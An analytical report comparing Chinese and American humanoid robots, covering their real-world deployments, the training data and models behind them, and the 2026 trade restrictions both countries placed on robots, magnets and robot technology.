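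Galbot also has robots in pharmacies in more than two dozen Chinese cities. They use a gripper and a suction cup to fetch medicines from shelves that typically hold 5,000 to 6,000 products. Galbot told Chen and colleagues that a robot prepares an item in about a minute and succeeds more than 95 percent of the time. At that rate, a 95 percent success rate would mean three failures an hour. In most failures, the robot doesn't grasp the item, which is much less dangerous than handing a customer the wrong medicine. The company has not timed the robots against people, but argues that they can make up for slower work by running continuously.

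Galbot's pharmacy robots, its S1 and AgiBot's G2 all have wheels. Several of China's most promising deployments therefore don't use the skill that won the sprint, running on two legs.

UBTech's Walker S2 works about half as fast as a person, and someone has to change its hands between tasks, according to TechSpot's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. At the Liuzhou training centre, which uses UBTech robots, a staff member told Chen and colleagues that the humanoids reach 20 percent of human speed or output on simple tasks but might catch up in two to three years.

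In many factories, a humanoid also competes with ordinary industrial robots. Geely's car brand Zeekr tested UBTech humanoids on sorting materials, moving boxes and handling components, but Geely said robotic arms and automated vehicles still do all the key tasks on its active assembly line. Xiaomi is training humanoids to install nuts at its Beijing car plant, but it says it has already automated 91 percent of assembly there, which leaves few manual jobs for them to take over.

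Humanoids may have a better opening in jobs that are awkward for a standard robot arm. Nexithon Technologies cites a Xinhua report that sewing robots from a company called Aitu separate pieces of fabric with 97 percent success and should pay for themselves in 18 months. Fabric bends and sticks together, so it is harder to handle than a rigid box. But separating it is a single task, and a specialised machine might do it as well as a humanoid.

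Far fewer humanoids are probably doing real work than have been sold. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were in place worldwide after 2025, but that only a few thousand were working. Tang Wenbin, who runs the Chinese robotics company Yuanli Lingji, said at an industry panel in March that "a lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working."

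### The work events at the Games

The 21 work events in Beijing tested some of the skills that sprinting does not. In the cable event, a robot had to find the connector, line it up and push with the right force. Other events covered industrial assembly and loading materials. According to Reuters, the most revealing moments come when something is slightly wrong, such as a cable at a bad angle or a package that shifts.

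Huawei, a technology partner of the Games, said that more than 40 percent of the events required full autonomy. That is at least 21 of the 51 events, but the count includes races, so the work events may not all have been autonomous. A team using remote control could still show that its robot's hands were strong and precise, but it would show very little about the robot's ability to work alone.

These events would be a better way to compare countries than the sprint if more foreign companies entered and the organisers published every attempt, because a winning time doesn't show how often the other robots dropped the cable. Yu Chao, chief executive of the Chinese company Lumos Robotics, said the Games could improve hardware, but that a robot has real value only once it can work where customers need it.

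### What American makers have shown

Agility Robotics has disclosed far more than its American rivals because it listed on the Nasdaq on 5 November 2026. Its robot, Digit, has birdlike legs and gripper-like hands (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*).

Digit's best-known job is at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes it lifting plastic bins from mobile robots and putting them on conveyors. Agility lists three robots at the site. They have moved more than 100,000 bins since 2024, with about 98 percent accuracy "while on-task". Nexithon Technologies notes that nobody has published how many bins each robot moves per hour, how long the robots are out of service or what share of tasks needs human help. Without those figures, readers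 can't tell from the total how fast the robots work or how often they run.

At a Schaeffler car-parts factory in South Carolina, Agility's Digit robot carries 25-pound (11-kilogram) baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor. It works behind a plexiglass barrier because it cannot detect people nearby. Schaeffler says it has three Digits in its American plants, but Agility's presentation lists eight. Agility may be counting robots under contract as well as those in use.

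Agility's revenue was $1.78 million in 2025, and about 64 percent of it came from related parties, meaning customers with other ties to the company, according to 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026). Providing its goods and services cost two and a half times its revenue, and its net loss was $138 million. Managers warned that without new money the company might not survive another year. It then raised $465 million through the merger that took it public and related financing.

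Agility's revenue in the first half of 2026 was only $174,362. The company plans to rent out Digit 5 for $8,500 a month, according to The Robot Report. At that price, the half-year's revenue would equal six months' rent on three or four robots. Older contracts may have been cheaper, but the revenue is still hard to reconcile with a large fleet working for paying customers. But Agility says that its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours and that nine customer sites have them or will soon.

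Agility's main hope is a contract for 1,000 Digit 5 robots worth over $300 million. The contract is with one related party and depends on Agility meeting milestones, as GeekWire also reports. Agility had built about ten of the new robots by November. The company claims Digit 5 can carry 50 pounds (23 kilograms), run for 20 hours and recharge in nine minutes, and plans to offer it to a first group of customers in early 2027, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger*.

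These customers will pay Agility $100,000 a year per robot, so a three-year contract would bring in $300,000 for each one. Agility spends $125,000 on materials for each robot of its previous model. Black sees a mismatch between the annual fee and the materials cost, but Agility pays for the materials only once. The comparison therefore makes the business look worse than it is, although Agility also has to install and maintain the robots.

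A robot's hourly cost to the customer depends heavily on how many hours it works. At $8,500 a month, a Digit that works 2,000 hours a year costs $51 an hour, while one that works 20 hours a day for 350 days costs less than $15. If the robot works at half a person's speed, an hour's worth of human work costs twice as much. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years. But GXO is expanding its use of Digit to two more sites, which is better evidence that the robot is useful than a demonstration video.

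The work rate is clearer for Figure's robot, Figure 02, which spent ten months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, putting sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture. It moved more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, according to *Former NASA Robotics Chief* (Ambrose, 2026). That is about one part every 50 seconds. Ambrose objects that the robot did only one task, which would not justify its cost for a medium-sized manufacturer. Humanoids are supposed to be worth their extra complexity because they can change jobs.

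Tesla's Optimus and Boston Dynamics' Atlas may be very capable, but neither has a public record of work comparable to those of the robots from AgiBot, Galbot or even Agility. Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Optimus was not yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories, and by late August the company still was not selling it to the public. Hyundai plans to have Atlas put car parts in order at its plant in Georgia from 2028.

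| Robot | Job | Number of robots | Reported speed | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Humanoid's Tianyi 2.0 | Shelving boxes | – | – | – |
| AgiBot's G2 | Testing tablets | 8 | 80–90% of human efficiency | – |
| Galbot's pharmacy robot | Fetching medicine | – | About one item a minute | Over 95% |
| UBTech's Walker S2 | Factory tasks | – | About half a person's speed | – |
| Agility's Digit | Moving bins at GXO | 3 | – | About 98% while on task |
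| Figure 02 | Loading metal parts at BMW | – | About 72 parts an hour | – |

Nearly all of these figures come from the makers or their customers, and the jobs differ too much to rank the robots by speed or success. The number of robots at work is easier to judge. Even if only a quarter of Galbot's claimed 1,000 factory robots are doing regular work, they far outnumber the Digits that Agility's customers have confirmed. China therefore probably leads in working humanoids, as long as robots with wheels count.

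### How a robot learns a manual task

Most companies now train robots for manual work with vision-language-action models, a type of robot foundation model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model that has learned from images and text on the internet. This model can recognise a cup and interpret "put the cup on the shelf", but it cannot yet control an arm.

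People then demonstrate the task. At Liuzhou, trainers wear headsets to see from the robot's viewpoint and guide its arms with handheld controllers. The robot records what its cameras see and how its joints move. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that, given the same images and instruction, it produces nearly the same movements. The simplest version minimises:

average of (predicted movement − demonstrated movement)²

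Unlike a robot learning to run in simulation, the model mostly imitates people, so it needs a person's time for every new example.

A robot that imitates the average of its trainers' movements can also fail. If half the trainers reach around the left side of a bottle and half around the right, the average movement hits the bottle. Many newer models avoid this by learning the range of good movements and choosing one.

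Small errors are a bigger problem. If the hand drifts a few centimetres from every path in the training data, the model has no close example to follow, and its next movement may be even worse. Trainers therefore try to record many conditions. At a centre run by the robot maker Leju, they change the lighting, put obstacles in front of a cup or swap its contents, according to China Daily's *Do androids dream of domestic feats?*. They also keep recordings of dropped cups so the robot can learn from failures.

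Recording every combination of ten objects, ten positions, ten kinds of lighting and ten surfaces once would take 10,000 recordings. A family kitchen has far more possible combinations, so a good model has to generalize from a small sample. The Chinese start-up X Square Robot is trying to widen that sample by collecting data in 100 households, where clutter and unfamiliar objects are normal.

### Why the data is scarce

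The robotics industry has about 500,000 hours of high-quality training data, according to industry estimates that the analyst Poe Zhao gave Chen and colleagues. Many in the industry think a general-purpose robot needs 100 million hours, 200 times as much. Most Chinese models have trained on less than 100,000 hours, according to a report by a Chinese government research institute that Xinhua cites. Touch data is especially scarce, because videos do not record how hard a finger presses or when an object begins to slip.

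Producing the data is often very inefficient. At the Liuzhou centre, an experienced trainer needs about 50 attempts to record one usable movement, and a novice may need 300. If each attempt takes 30 seconds, the experienced trainer spends 25 minutes producing 30 seconds of usable data. Staff said the centre had no clear path to profit because its costs are high and the data sells cheaply.

Chinese companies admit that they lack both enough data and a good "brain", according to *China's robot firms' lament* (Chen, 2026), an account of a July conference in Shanghai. Experts at another conference the next month said embodied AI was at least five years behind large language models (Yicai Global, *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say*, 2026). One of them, Zhang Jianzhong, runs the chip company Moore Threads, which stands to gain from larger models that need more chips. But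 he considered the shortage of physical data, which selling chips does not solve, an even greater challenge than the size of the models.

Investors are now putting more money into the software. Ant Group's robotics company, Robbyant, began raising outside money in August, and the start-up RoboScience announced a round of several hundred million yuan in November. Yao Maoqing, a co-founder of AgiBot, told Xinhua that a robot company without its own large AI model has no future. Some in the industry expect three to five companies to eventually dominate the market for these models. Most of China's roughly 140 humanoid makers would then depend on another company's software.

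### Do Chinese or American models work better?

No public test compares the best models from both countries. Xinhua reports that common evaluation standards for embodied AI are still in preparation, and companies usually choose their own tasks, robots and definitions of success. If one model picks up medicine boxes with a 95 percent success rate and another moves bins with a 98 percent rate, those results don't show which would do better at the same task.

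RoboChallenge, which Yuanli Lingji runs with the American AI platform Hugging Face, is the closest thing to a shared test. Its main test has 30 tabletop tasks, such as arranging flowers and plugging in a network cable. Each model attempts every task ten times on real robot arms. In January 2026 Spirit v1.5, a model from the Hangzhou company Spirit AI, took first place with 151 successes in 300 attempts (50.33 percent). π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, had 128 (42.67 percent).

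The gap is suggestive but far from decisive. If the two models were equally good and all attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6 percent of the time. The test conditions also favoured the Chinese model. Spirit v1.5 was newer, and its own developer prepared it, whereas the organisers adapted π0.5 themselves. Both companies have had most of a year to improve their models since then.

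The January result is still good evidence that a Chinese model can compete with a leading publicly available American one. It is much weaker evidence of how Chinese models compare with those that Figure, Tesla and Google keep private. The test also used fixed robot arms at a table, so it did not measure walking, balance or safety near people.

Success rates on easier tests can be badly misleading. Ambrose cites a Stanford report in which robots succeeded nearly 90 percent of the time in controlled simulations but at only 12 percent of household tasks. The household tasks were probably also longer and more complicated, so the move from simulation to reality probably explains only part of the gap. Still, the gap shows how easily a company could make an average model look excellent by choosing an easy test. Swissnex's *The Shape of Things to Come* concludes that vision-language-action models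 are not yet reliable enough for economically viable uses. That conclusion is a little too sweeping if the Nanchang robots perform as well as their managers say.

### Will China's larger number of robots produce better data?

The case for a future Chinese lead in software is that more robots will produce more data, leading to better models and more robot sales. Robert Wu, a technology investor in Shanghai, told Chen and colleagues that the industry has to overproduce for a while because collecting enough data requires a huge number of machines. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) makes a similar argument about China's publicly funded training sites, and adds that work in messy, real places improves the next model.

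The number of robots matters less than how much usable data each one produces. About 5,900 of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to data collection and research, by Counterpoint's breakdown. Suppose that each of them works eight hours a day on 300 days a year. At the rate of the Wuhan centre, where an eight-hour day gives three useful hours, they would produce:

5,900 × 3 × 300 ≈ 5.3 million hours a year

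At the rate of an experienced trainer in Liuzhou, where one attempt in 50 is usable, they would produce:

5,900 × 8 × 300 / 50 ≈ 280,000 hours a year

A rival as efficient as Wuhan could therefore collect more useful data than China with a tenth as many robots, if Chinese centres were only as efficient as Liuzhou. Even at Wuhan's rate, 5,900 robots would need almost 19 years to reach 100 million hours. A larger fleet or a method that needed less data from real robots would shorten that time.

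The amount of data collected so far suggests that many robots are producing very little. At Wuhan's rate, fewer than 600 robots could record 500,000 hours in a year. Thousands of humanoids have gone to laboratories and training centres, so either most of them arrived recently, or they spend much of their time idle, or most of what they record is unusable.

Entertainment robots, about a third of shipments, add even less. A dancing robot repeats a set routine on a flat floor and rarely picks anything up. Its recordings can help engineers find joints that overheat or wear out, but they contain almost nothing about touch or unfamiliar objects. Simulation already provides plenty of practice at movement. These robots probably help improve software mainly by bringing in money, some of which Unitree now spends on AI models.

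Robots with real jobs are the strongest part of the case for China's lead. A Galbot robot in a pharmacy handles thousands of products and fails in ways its trainers did not anticipate. If Galbot records those failures, it can use them to train the next version while a customer pays for the robot's work. American companies can do the same in warehouses and car plants, but so far they have far fewer robots there.

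## Have humanoid robots become a tool of trade policy?

Both the United States and China restricted trade in robots in 2026, but there is no sign that China has used finished humanoids to pressure another country. In July the United States blocked new foreign-made models. From 29 December China will require licences to export some legged robots and much of the technology behind humanoids. China has, however, used magnets as leverage, which affected at least one humanoid maker.

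Trade leverage is the ability to harm another country by withholding goods or market access. China's large share of humanoid sales is not enough to support the Hindustan Times' argument about "trade leverage", because leverage also requires that customers need the robots and have few substitutes.

The harm to the buyer also depends on what the seller withholds. A motor factory that can't buy magnets has to stop once its stock runs out. Withholding technology usually works more slowly. A foreign company that can't get Chinese designs might take an extra year to develop a good robot hand, or license one from another company.

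### Magnets came first

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and many products that contain them. Beijing said the reasons were national security and non-proliferation. Two of the metals, dysprosium and terbium, help neodymium magnets keep their strength when hot. The rules did not cover neodymium magnets without either metal. The motors in a humanoid's legs get hot, so many probably need magnets that the rules do cover.

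China's magnet exports fell quickly, and in May 2025 they were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. The shortage led Ford to stop making its Explorer in Chicago for a week. Elon Musk told investors that it had also affected Optimus, and that Beijing wanted assurances that Tesla would not use the magnets for military purposes.

That October, Beijing announced much wider rare-earth controls, then suspended them for a year as part of a truce. In return, Washington lowered some tariffs and postponed a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Trump had also threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, so both sides had reasons to settle, but China's controls had still done real harm and it won concessions for easing them.

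### The Pentagon lists Unitree

In June 2026 the Pentagon named Unitree a "Chinese military company". The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives two reasons. It describes Unitree as indirectly owned by the agency that supervises China's state-owned enterprises. It also treats Unitree's status as a "Little Giant", a Chinese government label for promising specialised companies, as assistance connected with military-industrial planning. Unitree's entry doesn't mention any sale of robots to the Chinese army.

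The listing brought no immediate sanctions, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. From 30 June 2026, a separate law bars the Pentagon from signing or renewing contracts with the 188 listed companies, and a year later it also bars the Pentagon from buying their products indirectly. This probably cost Unitree very little, since its customers are mostly universities, laboratories and Chinese companies.

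The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also warns that companies supplying a listed firm may run into American restrictions on exports to military users, and that Washington becomes more likely to restrict investment in the firm. Export restrictions would hurt Unitree more than investment restrictions, because its robots use Nvidia computers that Chinese companies cannot yet match. Baidu, one of X-Humanoid's shareholders, is also on the list.

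### The American ban on new foreign robots

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to authorise most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 it added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it may not authorise. The commission was acting on a finding by a group of security agencies that the White House had convened (FCC, 2026). The agencies said that foreign suppliers could disrupt the American economy, and that attackers could take control of networked robots or use them to spy on people.

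The law firm Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition. The robot must move on the ground, work at a distance from its operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. It must also have:

- a sensor that perceives its surroundings
- a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second
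- software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation

Nearly every humanoid meets these conditions, and so do many robot vacuum cleaners. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* reports that even warehouse vehicles that follow fixed paths may count. The rule excludes stationary factory arms and surgical robots. It also excludes drones, which the FCC had already restricted separately. In August the FCC narrowed a parallel ban on power inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, but Cooley (2026) describes no such change for robots.

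Chinese robots are the main target, as the headline *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots* (Alper and Shepardson, 2026) suggests. But the rule depends on where a robot is made, not on the company's nationality, so a new humanoid made in South Korea or Germany faces the same ban as one made in Hangzhou.

Even a robot that an American company assembles in Texas could count as foreign. The FCC borrowed its test from the government's "Buy American" rules, which generally require a company to make the product in the United States and American components to account for more than 65 percent of the cost of its parts. McKinsey estimates that actuators account for 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts. If a company imported all of its actuators, American components could account for at most 60 percent, and the robot would fail the test.

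Morgan Lewis notes that officials generally waive the 65 percent requirement for products already on general sale, although the company still has to make them in the United States. If the FCC applied the waiver broadly, a standard humanoid with Chinese joints might qualify once an American factory was making it, but a custom robot with the same joints might not.

The ban has large exemptions. In a fact sheet issued the same day, the FCC (2026) confirms that companies can keep importing and selling models it had already authorised, and that owners can keep using their robots. Makers of authorised robots may also keep issuing security fixes and similar updates until at least 1 January 2029. The ban doesn't affect purchases by federal agencies, which is odd for a security measure, though the Pentagon's own list restricts what the military can buy.

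A foreign maker can apply to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, for permission to sell new models. It has to disclose its owners, any support from a foreign government and the origin of every component. It also has to submit a timetable for manufacturing in the United States, name someone responsible for carrying it out and report progress every quarter. Applications close on 1 January 2028. The US government is therefore using access to its market to persuade companies to build factories in the country. Chinese makers with state investors would probably struggle to get approval even if they promised to build American factories.

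So far the ban has kept new Chinese robots out of the American market, but models already on sale there remain available. The ban will matter more each year, because Unitree launched a new humanoid in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and American buyers won't be able to buy any later models. Investors in Shanghai did not seem worried. A Hindustan Times article published three weeks after the ban took effect covered both the ban and Unitree's record stock market debut.

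### Tariffs wait until 2027

The United States has not yet put a special tariff on robots. *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026) describes an investigation the Commerce Department opened in September 2025 under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on security grounds. On 28 October 2026 Trump accepted the department's finding that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, but he ordered trade talks instead of tariffs. His proclamation names no country. If the talks fail, he could still choose tariffs, quotas or fees.

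The talks can run until 26 April 2027, according to *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng notes that the delay pushed any tariff past the midterm elections, in which the cost of living was the main issue for voters. Critics had warned that tariffs would make equipment more expensive for the American factories that Trump wants to help. According to the Taiwanese site Yam News, this was the third time in about three months that Trump chose talks after such an investigation. The earlier two investigations covered wind turbines and commercial aircraft.

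A tariff on machinery could also slow American efforts to replace Chinese robot parts. Sun finds that the United States imports about half of its machine tools, worth $5.8 billion in 2025, and has no confirmed maker that produces machines for grinding small gears in volume. A company that wanted to make reducers in Ohio would probably have to import those machines first. Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the components company Novanta, told the trade press that American industry most needed help with sensors, actuators and precision gears.

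U.S. robot makers still found the decision encouraging. Brendan Schulman, who handles government relations at Boston Dynamics, saw it as a strong sign that Washington would support a domestic supply chain, which would benefit his company.

### China's licences for legged robots

On 30 November 2026 China's commerce ministry and customs administration published their own controls in Announcement No. 63, which takes effect on 29 December. Exporters will need a licence for a legged robot that meets any one of the conditions below.

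| Property | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery, at rated load | At least 80 kg | At least 80 kg |
| Weight without battery | At least 65 kg | At least 65 kg |
| Working temperature | 55°C or hotter, or −30°C or colder | 55°C or hotter, or −30°C or colder |
| Communications | Radio station or satellite | Radio station or satellite |
| Top speed | At least 20 km/h | At least 25 km/h |
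| Range | At least 15 km | At least 25 km |
| Jump length | At least 60 cm | At least 100 cm |
| Climbing height | At least 30 cm | At least 80 cm |

Weight is only one of the conditions in these controls, and even a light robot dog needs a licence if it can climb a 30-centimetre step. Some English-language reports nonetheless describe them as controls on large or heavy robots. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026), for example, reassures readers that small consumer humanoids are well under the weight limit.

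The notice excludes robots with one or two legs, including humanoids of any size, unless they can be joined together into a controlled machine. Tiangong Ultra averaged about 42 kilometres per hour in the final, more than twice the speed threshold, yet on a plain reading X-Humanoid could export it without a licence for the hardware. The hardware rules apply mainly to four-legged robots, such as the B2 robot dog, which Unitree advertises as faster than 6 metres per second, or about 22 kilometres per hour.

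The rules for joints are also narrow. They cover only combined motor and gear units that are specially designed for one of the controlled robots and produce more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram. A joint that just passed 200 newton-metres would have to weigh about two kilograms or less. Modern Robotics & A.I. suggests the component rules could matter a great deal to foreign makers and mentions Tesla's Optimus, but a joint designed for a two-legged robot seems to fall outside them.

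The controls on software and technology are much broader, covering every kind of legged robot, including humanoids. The software includes operating systems, simulators and systems for collecting data and training models, as TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) also reports. The ten listed technologies include dexterous hands, flexible joints, navigation and motion control. A Chinese supplier would therefore probably need a licence to share the design of a humanoid joint with Tesla, but not to ship the finished joint. X-Humanoid might likewise need a licence to transfer the technology behind Tiangong Ultra's running program, but not to sell the robot.

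The notice doesn't specify whether software already installed on an exempt robot needs a separate licence. Officials probably don't intend to require one, because every humanoid needs an operating system to move and the requirement would make the exemption for two-legged machines almost worthless.

Customs officers will also be able to slow some exempt shipments. According to EconoTimes' *China Will Require Export Licenses for Certain Legged Robots Dec. 29* (2026), if a product comes close to the thresholds, its exporter must declare it as uncontrolled and list its exact specifications. If officers doubt the declaration, they can hold the goods until they are satisfied.

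The ministry justified the controls by citing military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. In Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), a spokesperson promised to approve applications that meet the requirements and said Beijing had told some trading partners in advance. The rules have not taken effect, so nobody can say how often officials will refuse applications. ChinaTechNews reports that Marina Zhang, who studies technology and geopolitics at the University of Technology Sydney, expects the immediate financial impact to be "relatively limited" because the industry is so young.

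The robot notice is final and separate from China's October draft, which would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some behind models, agents and computing clusters. Both could cover a robot foundation model, since the notice also applies to technology for deciding which task to do next. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The notice exempts only basic research on controlling movement and work, so Chinese developers who share robot software openly will need clearer guidance.

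### How good is the security case?

Robots can have military uses. In November the president of El Salvador posted a video of a robot dog shooting alongside Salvadoran soldiers during raids in Haiti. Days after Beijing announced its controls, footage appeared of a robot from the Chinese state weapons company Norinco crawling under barbed wire and dropping a mock explosive charge. According to ChinaTechNews, the report with the footage did not specify how many of the robots Norinco had built or whether they could act on their own. Both cases fit China's controls, which focus on rugged, mobile machines, better than they fit a ban that also covers vacuum cleaners.

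The American case depends more on the risk of hacking, and there is good evidence that Chinese humanoids have been vulnerable. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published details of a Bluetooth flaw in several Unitree models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. An attacker within range could take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. Unitree said soon afterwards that it had fixed most of the problems.

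Yet that evidence doesn't fully support the American rule. A robot made in Ohio could have the same flaw, and the FCC still allows sales of Chinese models it authorised before the ban. A security standard for all robots would address hacking more directly. Where a robot is made matters much more to the other American argument, which is about supply. ChinaTechNews' *Robotic vacuums may soon be banned. Here’s why* (2026) quotes a warning that foreign suppliers could disrupt supply chains "at a time of their choosing". This fear of leverage is reasonable after the magnet shortage of 2025.

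Australian roboticist Jonathan Roberts told the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, that cars, phones and smart home devices can already collect similar data. He also said that makers generally need some remote access so technicians can repair their robots. His point about data is fair, but unlike a hacked phone, a hacked robot could also walk through a factory or push someone over.

Beijing has long responded to American blacklists by accusing Washington of stretching national security to hold back Chinese companies. That complaint is harder to make now that Beijing also cites national security to control the software of humanoids used for entertainment in shopping centres. Unitree's best defence is a public pledge it signed in 2022, with Boston Dynamics and Agility, not to put weapons on its general-purpose robots. However, the pledge doesn't bind customers or address the Pentagon's point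 about state ownership.

### Buyers in other countries

Humanoid makers could end up competing for sales mainly outside China and the United States, since Chinese makers want to export more and can't bring new models to America. Anton van den Hengel, a machine learning professor at Adelaide University, told the ABC that a buyer in China can get a humanoid for $5,000, while similar American technology costs four or five times as much and is hard to buy. He thinks the American ban will spur on the Chinese industry. Any boost would have to come from Chinese makers working harder to sell elsewhere, since the ban itself takes away customers.

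Current foreign uses don't suggest much dependence. Japan Airlines has tested a humanoid at Tokyo's Haneda airport to help lift heavy containers, and robots have helped the police in Dubai. An airline or a police force could end a trial like this with little disruption.

India has needed Chinese parts more than Chinese robots. In February 2026 the organisers of an AI summit in New Delhi told Galgotias University to leave after one of its staff presented a Unitree robot dog as the university's own work. The university was embarrassed, but it could teach robotics without that machine. China's magnet controls had been much more serious for Indian industry. In June 2025 Reuters reported that India's largest carmaker, Maruti Suzuki, had cut its near-term production target for its first electric car by two thirds because of rare-earth shortages.

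China's new licences apply to exports to every country, so India, Japan and the United States will all need Beijing's approval for the listed technology. Officials can process one country's applications faster than another's, a power that also made the magnet licences useful in negotiations.

### Who has leverage over whom?

| What a country could withhold | Who would withhold it | What the other side could do | Cost imposed so far |
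|---|---|---|---|
| Finished humanoids | China | Keep older robots, use other machines or hire people | None known |
| Magnets | China | Use up stocks or wait for new factories elsewhere | Stopped car production and affected Optimus in 2025 |
| Humanoid software and designs | China | Develop or license its own | None, as licences start on 29 December |
| Access to the American market | United States | Sell older models there and new ones elsewhere | New models blocked since July |
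| Robot computers | United States | Use slower Chinese computers | None known |

China would achieve very little at present by withholding finished humanoids. Chinese makers sold roughly 2,300 abroad in the first half of 2026, worth about $61 million at the average price of $26,700 implied by Smart Analytics Global's forecast for the year. China and the United States trade hundreds of billions of dollars of goods a year, so neither government would change an important policy over such a sum. China would also lose sales in a market it wants to win.

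By contrast, China could disrupt foreign robot makers by withholding magnets, and would lose few sales itself. If a humanoid contains three kilograms of magnets at $100 a kilogram, to use illustrative figures, China would give up $300 of sales by refusing to export them. That could stop a company from finishing a robot with $46,000 of other parts, Morgan Stanley's estimate for Optimus. The threat will weaken as factories elsewhere make more magnets, but that will take years.

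The American ban has hurt Chinese makers, but less than its wording suggests. It covers only new models, and Chinese makers sell only about an eighth of their humanoids abroad, so even a ban on all models would have left them at least about seven eighths of their sales. The harm could increase if the American market grows quickly, because Chinese companies would miss those sales.

Washington may have more leverage through robot computers, because Chinese makers rely heavily on Nvidia. The United States tightened its chip export controls again shortly before the ABC's report. Blocking sales of these computers would hurt Unitree more than losing American customers for its newest models. But it would also give Chinese robot makers a strong reason to switch to domestic chips, and Nvidia would lose the business.

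China could gain leverage from humanoids themselves if foreign factories came to rely on them for daily work and on their makers for spare parts and software updates. The American ban makes that much less likely in the United States, but not in countries that keep buying new Chinese models. For now, few humanoids anywhere do essential work.
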